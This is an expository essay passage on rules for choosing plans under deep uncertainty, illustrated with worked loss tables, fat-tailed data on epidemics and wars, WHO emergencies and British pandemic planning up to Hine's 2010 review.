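# Planning for ordinary and extreme cases when the future of a technology is uncertain

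## Ordinary cases, extreme cases and the rules for choosing a plan

Planning under uncertainty means choosing a policy, a budget or a design before anyone knows which of several possible futures will occur. A health ministry buys medicines before it knows which disease will spread. A legislature writes safety rules for a new technology before it knows whether the technology will cause a serious accident. Planners have long faced this problem in flood defence, military procurement and nuclear engineering, and they now face it in policy on artificial intelligence.

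Planners usually deal with uncertainty by picking a design case, the scenario that they build a plan, rule or institution to handle. It can be a story, such as an influenza pandemic of a certain severity, or a number. For electricity, British regulations of 2014 set it at an expected three hours of short supply a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026). A design case is ordinary if it falls within the range planners would expect from past experience. It is extreme if it is rare and does many times as much harm as the ordinary case. A plan for the extreme case may work badly if events turn out ordinary, and a plan for the ordinary case may collapse if they don't.

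An extreme case can differ from ordinary ones in degree or in kind. A river that rises two metres above any flood on record differs in degree, and a higher wall still helps. A new disease may spread in a way that no earlier epidemic did, and then a larger stock of the old medicine helps very little because the event differs in kind. In the most extreme cases of this second type, people cannot specify even the nature of the harm they face, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls ignorance in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). Formal decision theory has little to offer there. The economist Charles Manski notes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) that the theory starts from a list of everything that might happen and leaves out whatever nobody thought to list. Against unlisted harms, planners have to rely on transferable capacity,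 meaning staff, money, equipment or legal powers that are useful in events other than the design case.

### Three plans and two cases

Theorists have proposed several rules for choosing a plan when planners can list the possible harms. A small example shows where the rules differ. An authority must adopt one of three plans. Plan A prepares for the extreme case. Plan B prepares for the ordinary case. Plan C is adaptive, so the authority starts small and expands its effort when it sees a trigger, an observation it chose in advance. The losses below include the cost of the plan and the harm it fails to prevent, in arbitrary units.

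| Plan | Loss in the ordinary case | Loss in the extreme case |
|---|---|---|
| A (for the extreme case) | 30 | 100 |
| B (for the ordinary case) | 10 | 500 |
| C (adaptive) | 15 | 200 |

No plan is best in both cases, and none is worse than another in both. If a plan were worse in both, the authority could reject it without objection. The rules below are for choosing among these plans.

### Least expected loss

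The oldest of them tells the planner to weight each loss by its probability and take the plan with the smallest total. If p is the probability of the extreme case, then

expected loss = (1 − p) × loss in the ordinary case + p × loss in the extreme case.

This comes to 30 + 70p for plan A, 10 + 490p for plan B and 15 + 185p for plan C. B and C are equal when 305p = 5, at a probability of about 1.6%. C and A are equal when 115p = 15, at about 13%. So B is the best plan below 1.6%, C is best between 1.6% and 13%, and A is best above 13%.

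| Probability of the extreme case | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30.7 | 14.9 | 16.9 |
| 5% | 33.5 | 34.5 | 24.3 |
| 20% | 44 | 108 | 52 |

The authority should adopt plan A even when the chance of the extreme case is only one in seven. It will then appear to have overspent six times out of seven. By itself, an ordinary outcome is therefore poor evidence that a plan for the extreme case was a mistake.

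*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) reviews theorems that support the rule. Beginning with the statistician Leonard Savage's work in 1954, they show that anyone who satisfies certain plausible axioms of rational choice must act as if minimising an expected loss of some kind. The rule also allows a planner to count a disaster as worse than its financial cost. An authority that minds a loss of 500 far more than five losses of 100 can enter a figure above 500 in the table.

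The difficulty is estimating the probability, p. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) use the term deep uncertainty for situations in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that would supply them. The term also covers disagreement over how to value the outcomes. Cost-benefit analysis has been at the core of US federal rulemaking since 1981, and Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes deep uncertainty as the method's major blind spot, for which decision science has no agreed remedy.

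Some writers deny that the blind spot exists. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, argues that deep uncertainty is an incoherent idea in practical policymaking, since officials have to choose and every choice is an implicit bet. In the three-plan example, an authority that prefers B to C is acting as if the extreme case had a probability below 1.6%, even if it says publicly that forecasting is impossible. Sunstein grants that an observer can infer probabilities from people's choices, but remarks that one could do the same with the choices of two Labrador retrievers, and it would not follow that the dogs had any evidence about the odds.

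Sunstein seems right about that, but the disagreement matters less in practice than its intensity suggests. Sunstein also thinks that complete uncertainty is rare in regulation and that officials can usually give a range. If the authority knows only that p lies between 2% and 12%, Plan C is best throughout the range, so a more precise estimate would not change the decision. If the range is 1% to 30%, each of the three plans is best somewhere in it, so the authority needs either better evidence or a different rule.

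Phillips-Robins concedes that very small probabilities of enormous losses cause a separate problem. Some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a tiny chance of destroying the Earth. If an agency puts a high enough price on extinction, the expected cost of running the accelerators exceeds the benefits, however small the chance. The problem is worse when the distribution of harm has a fat tail, meaning that very large events are rare but common enough to account for much of the total harm, because the result then depends on the part of the distribution with the least data. Phillips-Robins would still have agencies start from the numbers, and would ask them for a plausible argument in words whenever the result depends on a tiny probability.

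### Maximin

A planner can also leave probabilities out altogether. Under maximin, the planner finds the worst loss that each plan could bring and takes the plan for which that figure is smallest:

choose the plan that minimises the maximum of (loss in the ordinary case, loss in the extreme case).

The name comes from theorists who measure welfare instead of losses, and so maximise the minimum. The worst losses are 100 for A, 500 for B and 200 for C, so the planner adopts A whatever the value of p. If the extreme case had a probability of one in 10,000, the planner would lose 20 more than under plan B almost every time in order to save 400 in the extreme case, a saving worth 0.04 on average.

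Few people defend maximin as a general rule. According to Sunstein, the philosopher John Rawls recommended it for cases where the chooser cannot assign probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and would find the worst result of the other options unacceptable. Stephen Gardiner later built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be credible. In Gardiner's example, a person who takes the first option either gets $100 or is shot, and a person who takes the second gets either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second if they had no idea of the odds.

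Whether the rule applies depends mostly on the condition about gains, which real policy seldom meets. If an authority could remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe while giving up almost nothing, the choice would be obvious without a theory. In Sunstein's examples of contested cases, removing the danger means giving up a lot. Rapid cuts in greenhouse gas emissions would raise energy prices and, with them, unemployment and poverty. Removing the worst scenarios for artificial intelligence would also remove large gains in health and income.

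Economists have also long complained that maximin amounts to infinite aversion to risk. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a new heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a long-term defect that the trials missed. A regulator following maximin would reject it. Sunstein replies that the complaint assumes probabilities, while defenders offer the rule for situations that have none. They can both be right, because the drug example includes a probability, which makes it a good argument against maximin where probabilities exist and a weak one elsewhere. Phillips-Robins also raises an objection that is harder to answer. No policy rules out the worst pandemic, and if every plan leaves some chance of the same worst outcome, maximin gives no reason to choose one plan over another.

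In an earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but allowed exceptions, including cases where nobody can assign probabilities. The 2024 essay turns the exceptions into two questions that officials can often answer without knowing the odds: how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what the authority would lose by guarding against it. Maximin favours banning a technology that might either bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cost $10 million, which looks foolish if society can easily absorb the loss. The case for Plan A is stronger, because it does 400 better than Plan B in the extreme case and 20 worse in the ordinary one. Sunstein considers strong protective measures reasonable, even at the risk of taking too many, when the possible harm is catastrophic and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

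### Minimax regret

Anderson and Zachary point out an odder defect of maximin. Suppose the example also includes a catastrophe so large that preparation makes little difference, with losses of 1,000 under A, 990 under B and 995 under C. A planner who follows maximin then switches to B, which saves 10 in the catastrophe but gives up the 400 that plan A would save in the extreme case.

Minimax regret repairs this. Regret is the loss that a plan causes beyond that of the best plan for the outcome that occurred:

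regret = loss of the plan in a case − smallest loss of any plan in that case.

The planner finds the largest regret for each plan and adopts the plan whose largest regret is smallest. In the ordinary case B does best, so the regrets are 20 for A and 5 for C. In the extreme case A does best, so the regrets are 400 for B and 100 for C. The largest regrets are 20 for A, 400 for B and 100 for C, and the planner chooses A. The catastrophe would add regrets of only 10 for A, 0 for B and 5 for C, so the planner would still choose A.

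Maximin and minimax regret agree here, but *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024) describes maximin as protection from bad scenarios and minimax regret as protection from missing the benefits of good ones. Anderson and Zachary tried both rules on random problems with three decisions and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost between 0 and 1. The average cost was slightly lower when they minimised the worst regret (0.329) than when they minimised the worst cost (0.343).

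The rules also lead to different choices when a planner can split the budget. If losses scale with each plan's share of the budget, putting 83% into plan A and 17% into plan C lowers the largest regret from 20 to about 17, while a planner using maximin would still put everything into A. Manski proves a general result of this kind for medical treatments and defends such mixtures as a way to limit two possible errors at once.

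Public bodies like minimax regret because it gives them a fixed procedure. Anderson and Zachary observe that a planner whose decision will enrich some firms and disappoint others would rather not defend invented probabilities. Climate researchers also use the rule. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) scored 100 policies in 100 states of the world and selected the one with the lowest maximum regret. It found that making policy robust to model uncertainties leads to faster cuts in CO2 emissions.

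Britain uses this rule, under the name Least Worst Regret, to decide how much electricity capacity to buy. Analysts price a shortage at the cost of cutting off consumers and a surplus at the cost of new plant. For 2027/28 they recommended buying 5.0 gigawatts, which was 0.4 gigawatts more than the rule produced. The expert panel that advises the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero attributed the need for this addition to a change of method that left fewer scenarios in the regret calculation. The remaining scenarios implied a smaller purchase than ministers were used to, and the system operator added the difference by hand.

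The rule's main weakness is that the choice of scenarios can determine the result, although planners don't have to choose probabilities. Anderson and Zachary prove that, under fairly general conditions, a decision about n continuous quantities depends on at most n + 1 scenarios, however many the planners consider. According to NESO's *Methodology Review*, Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, had a similar worry in 2016 that one scenario, Gone Green, could produce false positives in grid investment decisions.

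Adding a plan that the authority would never adopt can also change which plan it chooses. Suppose someone proposes plan D, a gamble that would gain 80 in the ordinary case and lose 1,000 in the extreme case. Its largest regret is 900, so the authority will not adopt it. But D is the best plan in the ordinary case, so adding it raises plan A's largest regret to 110, while plan C's stays at 100. The authority therefore switches from A to C. A firm that wanted the authority to choose plan C would have a reason to propose plan D.

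In *CSNP*, a review of decision methods for Britain's future grid plan, Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) judged Least Worst Regret overly cautious because it does not account for how likely each scenario is. They recommended that planners assign probabilities to the scenarios, vary them across a plausible range, and look for a decision that remains the best or close to it throughout. Plan C meets this standard if the range is 2% to 12%.

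### Acceptable performance across many futures

The fourth rule gives up the search for a single best plan. Lempert and colleagues call a strategy robust if it performs reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures. They liken it to what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, in which people look for an option that clears a set standard and then stop looking. In a formula, a plan is acceptable if

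loss of the plan in each case ≤ the limit that the authority has set for that case.

If the limit is 25 in the ordinary case and 250 in the extreme case, only plan C passes, because A fails in the ordinary case and B fails in the extreme one.

Lempert and colleagues also offer a version without fixed limits, in which the planner divides each regret by the best result available in that future. They reason that falling $100 short matters more when the best strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1,000,000. Applied to losses, this gives plan A a relative regret of 200% in the ordinary case, because it loses 30 when a loss of 10 was possible. Plan B has a relative regret of 400% in the extreme case. Plan C's relative regret never exceeds 100%, so a planner who would have picked A using undivided regret picks C instead.

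The rule suits decisions in which many parties must agree but have different forecasts or values. It can also help keep them talking. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that advice based on predictions can undermine trust when surprises are certain. Robust decision making is a method that uses computers to apply the idea behind the rule to thousands of futures or more. The rule appeals less to people who would risk a lot for one large gain, as some entrepreneurs do.

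The rule's weak point is that its result depends on where the limits are set. Raising the ordinary limit from 25 to 30 makes plan A acceptable alongside C, while lowering the extreme limit to 150 instead leaves no acceptable plan. Planners still have to make the judgement that other rules put into a probability or a list of scenarios, but here they make it by deciding what is good enough, which elected officials can at least debate openly.

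### When the warning comes late

Plan C did well under two of the four rules, and many planners would choose it by instinct. Lempert and colleagues regard adaptive strategies as the usual way to make a plan robust. A firm follows an adaptive strategy when it launches a product in a test market, then expands distribution if sales are good and withdraws the product if they are not.

Plan C's appeal depends on its loss of only 200 in the extreme case, which assumes that the trigger appears early enough for the authority to act on it. Suppose that the warning comes late, or that officials see it and hesitate, and the loss is 400. The expected loss of C becomes 15 + 385p. This equals the expected loss of B when 105p = 5 and that of A when 315p = 15, so all three plans tie when p is one in 21, or about 4.8%. B is better than C at lower probabilities, and A is better than C at higher ones. C is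 therefore never strictly best, whereas before it was the best plan over a wide range of probabilities.

Plan C also does badly under the other rules. It fails the limit of 250, and its relative regret in the extreme case rises to 300%, so plan A is again the choice under that version of the rule. An authority that proposes to start small should therefore tell the public who watches for the trigger, how long before the harm it would appear, and what happens when it does. Lempert and colleagues warn that decision makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices. Delay also causes losses, and as Sunstein points out, the lack of information that makes waiting attractive also makes those losses hard to calculate.

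Plan A depends on a similar assumption, that the extreme case will be the one the authority prepared for. If one extreme event in four is of a different kind, and plan A does no better than plan B in those events, plan A's average loss in extreme cases rises from 100 to 200. Plan C has the same average loss when warning is timely, and it costs half as much as plan A in ordinary conditions.

### How a plan for the extreme case fails in ordinary conditions

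Plan A loses 20 more than plan B when events turn out ordinary. This extra loss comes from protecting against the extreme case, and it is not a failure if the authority knew how large it would be and had good reason to accept it. But a plan for the extreme case can still fail in ordinary conditions in four ways.

A plan that guards against extreme cases may cost too much. This is most likely when the people who choose the plan do not pay for it. A blackout would damage the reputation of Britain's electricity system operator, but the operator bears none of the cost of buying too much capacity. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's panel therefore presumes that the operator naturally tends to buy slightly too much, though the panel has no evidence that the operator has substantially exploited its position.

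Planning for the worst case may divert resources from other dangers. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many potential catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser hazards with known probabilities, some as high as 90%. If the society spends heavily to remove even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for hazards that are almost certain to occur. This can happen even when the total budget looks reasonable.

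A precaution may do direct harm. A stay-at-home order prevents infections in a severe epidemic, but it closes schools and workplaces even when the epidemic is mild. Sunstein also gives the example of strict rules on genetically modified crops, which could deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition. Some precautions even create the danger they are meant to reduce. Phillips-Robins mentions missile defence, which might make a nuclear war less deadly or might set off the escalation that leads to one.

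Finally, planning for the extreme case may use up public trust. Emergency plans work only if people follow instructions, and under a plan for the extreme case they must do so in ordinary conditions as well. People who have closed their businesses for a disaster that never came may refuse the next time, especially if officials presented the design case as a forecast. The accounts for an ordinary year don't show this decline in trust. If people refuse when the extreme case does arrive, the authority will have paid 30 for plan A and counted on a loss of 100, but its actual loss will be much closer to the 500 of plan B.

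## How often extreme cases arrive and how much harm they carry

Choosing among plans is easier for an authority that knows roughly how likely the extreme case is and how much harm it would do. Experts usually state the likelihood as a chance per year, but officials hold their posts for several years and institutions last for decades. If the annual chance is p and does not change, then

chance of at least one event in n years = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

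An annual chance of 3%, which is the British estimate for pandemics, comes to 14% over five years and 60% over thirty.

| Annual chance | Over 5 years | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 60% | 95% |
| 1% | 5% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.25% | 1% | 7% | 22% |

A minister who serves for five years has an 86% chance of never facing an event that has a 3% chance of happening each year. Even over a thirty-year career, the chance of never facing a 1%-a-year event is about three in four. Most officials who prepare for such events will therefore leave office with their preparations unused, and a successor who needs to save money may cut them.

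Even a few decades without an extreme event are only weak evidence that such events are rare. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that the annual chance of an event is 3% or 0.3%. Five years without an event should raise the official's confidence in the lower figure from 50% to 53%, and thirty years should raise it to about 70%. The official would need about 109 years without an event to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

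The formula also assumes that the annual chance stays constant, but the annual chance of epidemics has changed over time. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945 and found that the number per year varied ninefold. They measured each epidemic's intensity as its deaths per year as a share of world population. They estimate that the annual chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was about 1 in 91 when that influenza struck and is about 1 in 400 today. For an epidemic as intense as COVID-19, the annual chance is about 1 in 59.

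Marani and colleagues also considered a scenario in which governments did nothing to slow COVID-19, and assumed it would have killed eight times as many people. The chance of a pandemic that deadly is 1 in 209 in any year, or 38% over a lifetime of 100 years. They think environmental change could triple the rate at which new diseases emerge, which would raise the lifetime chance to 76%. A planner who used a long-run average could get an estimate several times too high or too low.

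### A few events do most of the harm

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, listed 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median epidemic killed 76,000 and the average one 4.9 million. The average is so much higher because five epidemics account for about 87% of all the deaths, by the list's central estimates: the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian, the 1918 influenza, HIV/AIDS and the plague pandemic that began in 1855. The list dates from April 2020, when COVID-19 had killed some 133,500 people. With COVID-19 counted at 22 million deaths, an estimate that Phillips-Robins cites, the five largest epidemics still account for 83%.

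To estimate how likely the largest epidemics are, Cirillo and Taleb fitted a curve to the epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, roughly a third of the list. For very high death tolls, the curve implies that an epidemic is still about a quarter as likely to exceed ten times a given toll as to exceed the toll itself. By contrast, most American men are within a few inches of 5 feet 9, and nobody has ever reached 9 feet.

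Cirillo and Taleb estimated a tail so fat that the average death toll would be infinite, because the death tolls of ever larger epidemics rise faster than their probability falls. An epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, so they capped the toll at the world population of 7.7 billion. With that cap, the average for epidemics above their threshold was 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. If they are right, even a careful planner who relies on the record will underestimate the average large epidemic by about a third, because the record is too short to include the worst possible epidemics.

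They may be wrong about the curve. In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, Corral (2020) reanalysed the same list and found that a log-normal distribution, whose tail eventually thins faster, explains the data equally well. The list is also incomplete. It includes only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, and omits ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people.

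These criticisms hardly affect the share of deaths from the largest epidemics. That share comes from adding up deaths, and including the missing smaller epidemics would lower it only a little. The choice of curve matters when a planner estimates how much worse a current epidemic could get. Corral estimated the average final toll of an epidemic that has already killed one million people. It is about 21 million based on past epidemics of that size, about 109 million under the log-normal curve, and infinite under the power law, the type of curve that Cirillo and Taleb favour. These estimates differ too much to be used for planning hospital capacity, but they all imply that the final toll may be far higher than one million.

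Deaths in war are similarly concentrated. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) studied 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003. The median war caused 7,900 battle deaths. The Second World War caused 16.6 million, nearly five times as many as all 38 interstate wars since 1946 combined. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) fitted a power law to the 51 largest wars, and on that curve a war ten times as large is about 30% as likely. The timing of wars was consistent with a constant rate of outbreak, so a long gap since the last very large war does not show that the danger has passed.

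Clauset and colleagues also studied how wars grow. Using yearly data from 1946 to 2008, they found that fighting can intensify tenfold or even a hundredfold from one year to the next, and that such jumps are about as common as equally large falls. Civil wars tend to die down once they become very large, while wars between states carry a persistent risk of further escalation, though the yearly data cover few of those. This is a problem for an adaptive plan that waits for fighting to reach a certain size before expanding the army, because a small war may be a hundred times larger the next year and the army would have to expand just as fast.

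When a few events cause most of the harm, an agency can have an excellent record on ordinary problems and still be unprepared for the most harmful ones. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes a hypothetical fire insurer that studies every big fire and finds a way to prevent similar ones. After a few decades the insurer has eliminated 95% of fires, but the once-a-century fires have other causes and remain as likely as before. The medium-sized fires that might have served as a warning no longer happen.

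The essay concludes that the insurer's expected loss is still infinite. Readers correctly objected that policy limits cap what any insurer can lose, but the insurer's problem does not depend on infinite losses. Preventing the smaller half of the epidemics on Cirillo and Taleb's list would have averted about 0.2% of the deaths.

### Nine international health emergencies

International health alarms are much more common than global catastrophes. The head of the World Health Organization (WHO) has declared nine public health emergencies of international concern under regulations adopted in 2005. The term covers extraordinary events that threaten other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response.

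| Emergency | Declared | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | April 2009 | August 2010 |
| Polio | May 2014 | Still in force |
| Ebola in West Africa | August 2014 | March 2016 |
| Zika | February 2016 | November 2016 |
| Ebola in eastern Congo | July 2019 | June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | January 2020 | May 2023 |
| Mpox | July 2022 | May 2023 |
| Mpox (new variant) | August 2024 | September 2025 |
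| Ebola in Congo and Uganda | May 2026 | Still in force |

Phillips-Robins reserves the term catastrophic risk for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. By that standard, only COVID-19 became a global catastrophe. The H1N1 influenza also spread around the world, but Cirillo and Taleb put its death toll between 152,000 and 575,000. One in nine declared emergencies is only a rough guide, because so few cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to nearly 50%. The rate also depends on how readily the WHO declares an emergency. The WHO declined three times to declare one for the Ebola epidemic in eastern Congo before doing so in July 2019.

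Some of the other eight emergencies might have grown much larger without the international response, and several were disasters for the countries involved, so it would be a mistake to count them as false alarms. The 2026 Ebola emergency began with 65 deaths and 246 suspected cases in the Congolese province of Ituri, according to WAM's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo, Uganda a global public health emergency* (2026). The WHO judged at the time that the outbreak did not meet the criteria for a "pandemic emergency", a more serious category. By 17 November it had counted 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in Congo, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and a day later it kept the emergency in force.

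The current Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is the second-largest in history, according to Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency*, and it has killed more than twice as many people as the Congolese epidemic of 2018–2020. It is an extreme case for the health ministry in Kinshasa but an ordinary one for a health ministry in Europe, since distant outbreaks of this kind occur every few years. Planners therefore have to decide whose losses to count before a base rate is useful to them.

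### Weitzman's argument about fat tails

If a few events cause most of the harm, a cost-benefit analysis that omits them may be badly wrong. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that including them can cause just as much trouble, because the rarest outcomes may then determine the whole result. Phillips-Robins explains the argument using climate change, Weitzman's subject.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated a 90% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the Earth by between two and five degrees. That leaves about a 5% chance of more than five degrees, but nobody knows how that 5% is distributed. Under a normal distribution, warming above six degrees or so is very unlikely. Under a fat-tailed distribution, the chance of warming above ten degrees is more than 1%. Some physical processes, such as the release of methane from thawing permafrost,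 could cause such warming, but scientists cannot say how likely they are.

Weitzman then assumed, as is standard, that an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. In the formulas economists commonly use, the dollar's value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, so a disaster that destroys almost everything causes a loss of welfare with no upper limit.

The expected loss is finite only if the probability falls faster than the harm grows. Suppose there is a 1-in-100 chance of losing 100, a 1-in-200 chance of losing 200, a 1-in-400 chance of losing 400, and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. If the probability instead fell to a quarter each time the loss doubled, the possibilities would add 1, then 1/2, then 1/4, and so on, for a total of 2.

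Weitzman showed that, under certain assumptions about uncertainty and preferences, the expected loss from climate change is infinite and society should be willing to give up nearly all its income to avoid the risk. He called this result the dismal theorem.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under restrictive assumptions, including that the loss of welfare becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. Phillips-Robins also rejects infinite losses. Extinction limits how bad things can get, and people who accept some risk of death in exchange for other benefits evidently do not regard their own death as infinitely bad.

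A limit on losses makes the total finite, but someone has to choose the limit. In the first series above, the expected loss is 8 if losses stop at 12,800 and 9 if they stop at 25,600. With a fatter tail, the expected loss would depend far more on the limit chosen. Phillips-Robins accepts that any limit is arbitrary and takes this as a reason not to read the results too literally.

The economist Robert Pindyck questioned whether fat tails should matter so much to policy. If welfare losses are limited, the case for action depends on the whole distribution of harm, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one. Planners can therefore make the case for action by showing that moderately bad outcomes are likely, without relying on extreme ones.

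These replies refute the claim of an infinite loss and the conclusion that society should spend almost everything on one danger. They do not justify ignoring extreme cases, which amounts to assigning them a probability of zero. Phillips-Robins noted in 2022 that some of the climate models the US government used to price carbon emissions did this by leaving out the extreme outcomes of warming.

### Other reasons to plan for the rare case

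Expected loss may understate the case for preparing if a disaster is irreversible. After an ordinary flood, people rebuild and revise the plan for the next one. Extinction allows no second attempt, and some researchers hold that it would be far worse than a disaster that killed most people but left survivors who could recover. Smaller disasters can also do lasting damage that the death toll doesn't measure. Clauset and colleagues suggest that one war with 500,000 deaths is arguably worse than several smaller wars because its indirect consequences are greater. But societies can recover even from severe disasters, as Europe did from the Black Death, so a planner who appeals to irreversibility has to explain what would prevent recovery.

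Rare dangers may also deserve more attention because other people neglect them. Phillips-Robins gives three explanations for this neglect. People tend to ignore small probabilities and events outside their own experience. Protection against a pandemic benefits even those who don't pay for it, so each country or firm has a reason to let others pay. And voters seldom reward a politician for preventing a disaster that would have occurred decades later. Where little work has been done, the first few million dollars may achieve a lot. Neglect becomes a weaker reason to spend as funding grows, so it supports a modest budget better than a very large one.

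Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have another argument for concentrating on difficult cases. They are unsure how hard their problem is, and they reason that extra work helps most when the outcome is most uncertain. Suppose a project would halve the odds of disaster. If the chance of disaster is 50%, the project lowers it to 33%, a drop of 17 percentage points. If the chance is 1%, the drop is half a point, and if it is 99%, the drop is one point.

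A planner might think there is an 80% chance of being in the easy world, where the chance of disaster is 1%, and a 20% chance of being in the balanced world, where it is 50%. If halving the odds of disaster is equally difficult in both worlds, the planner should still prefer a project designed for the balanced world, because it does about eight times as much good on average. But disaster may be much easier to prevent in the easy world.

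The argument leads to pessimistic design cases only for people who are fairly optimistic to begin with. Someone who believes disaster is 99% likely should concentrate on scenarios that are better than they expect, where success is still possible. By the same reasoning, the authority in the previous section's example should prepare for something other than the catastrophe, because preparation made almost no difference to it.

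Two further arguments come from computer security. An attacker looks for the weakest point in a system, so a flaw that random events would almost never expose may be the first one the attacker finds. Probabilities based on past accidents are a poor guide in such cases, and it is realistic to plan for the worst. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message partly because a code that is secure under that assumption is also secure when nobody is listening.

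This second argument is much weaker outside cryptography. A strong code causes its users almost no inconvenience on an ordinary day, so a design for the extreme case also works well in the ordinary one, whereas a stay-at-home order disrupts people's lives even if the extreme case never arrives. Before copying the cryptographers, a planner should check how disruptive the precaution would be if nothing happened. It is also possible that no available design can handle the worst case, and an authority that insists on handling it may end up with no plan for the cases it could have managed.

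### Weak numbers and rival catastrophes

Many of these arguments depend on probabilities that nobody can measure well. The problem is modest for an event with a 1% annual chance, which a few centuries of records can help check, but severe for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Phillips-Robins cites the legal scholar Richard Posner's minimum estimate of the cost of human extinction, $600 trillion. By that estimate, a measure that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $600 million, and one that lowers it by one in a billion is worth $600,000. No record of past events could show which figure is right. The analysis behind a one-in-a-billion estimate is also far more likely than one in a billion to contain a mistake, which could make the estimate too high or too low.

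As a partial remedy, Phillips-Robins proposes that the less reliable the estimate for a new programme is, the more weight officials should give to what they know about how much good similar programmes usually do. An estimate that a policy will save billions of lives, for example, is more likely to contain a calculation error than an estimate that it will save ten. In some models, a policy's expected benefit falls as its advocates claim larger effects for it.

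Ignoring every tiny probability is also unsatisfactory. Suppose a programme is almost certain to save a million lives. Most people would accept a slightly lower chance of success to save many times more lives, and would then accept the same trade again. After enough trades, the chance of success is tiny, even though each trade looked like an improvement. Anyone who rejects the final programme has to reject one of the trades, and it is hard to say which. In practice, an agency can avoid the puzzle by requiring a plausible argument in words, as Phillips-Robins asks.

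A sound argument for spending heavily to prevent one catastrophe can often be matched by equally sound arguments for preventing others. Phillips-Robins's list of possible catastrophes includes pandemics, nuclear war, extreme climate change, supervolcanoes, asteroids, bioterrorism and artificial intelligence. If the dismal theorem obliged society to spend nearly all its income on the climate, similar reasoning would oblige it to spend nearly all its income on preventing nuclear war as well, which it could not do. Pindyck also raised this objection. A planner has to rank the dangers using the same weak estimates.

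The more dangers a country faces, the stronger the case for capacity it can use against many of them. Suppose it faces 20 independent hazards, each with a 1% chance of occurring in any year. Over five years, a plan that works for only one hazard has a 5% chance of being needed, while staff, stores and legal powers that help with all 20 have a 63% chance. A minister who pays for the shared capacity will therefore probably see it used.

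## British pandemic planning from 2005 to 2020

For fifteen years before Covid-19, British governments prepared for a severe pandemic, and nearly all their preparation was for influenza. Two pandemics tested these plans, which were designed for a far more severe influenza than that of 2009 and for a different disease from Covid-19. Official reviews after each pandemic reached almost opposite verdicts on much the same approach to planning.

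The planning began after a new strain of bird flu, H5N1, appeared in late 2003 and the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that a pandemic might follow. A committee of British ministers first met on the subject in December 2005, and in November 2007 the Department of Health and the Cabinet Office published a national framework. Hine (2010) describes its main provisions in *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*. The government would stockpile enough antiviral medicine to treat half the population. It would hold "sleeping contracts" for vaccine, which would take effect once the WHO declared a pandemic and could cover everyone in the country. People with symptoms would get medicine through a telephone and internet service instead of visiting a doctor. Borders would stay open, and large public events would go ahead.

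### A design case of 750,000 deaths

The design case was a reasonable worst-case scenario, the British government's term for the severe but plausible version of a risk that officials use for planning. It is not a forecast. In this one, half the population fell ill and 2.5% of those people died:

deaths = population × share who fall ill × share of the ill who die

= 60 million × 50% × 2.5% = 750,000.

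In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024) puts British deaths from the 1918–20 influenza at about 228,000, less than a third of that number.

Hine heard doubts about the multiplication. A planner who takes the worst believable value for every factor gets a total that is much less likely than any one of those values. Suppose one influenza pandemic in ten makes at least half the population ill, and one in ten kills at least 2.5% of those who fall ill. If the two are independent, only one pandemic in a hundred does both. Dangerous traits may tend to occur together, which would make the combination less rare, but planners would need evidence of that. Hine thought the word "reasonable" misled people by suggesting a fairly likely event, and recommended that a working group review the calculation.

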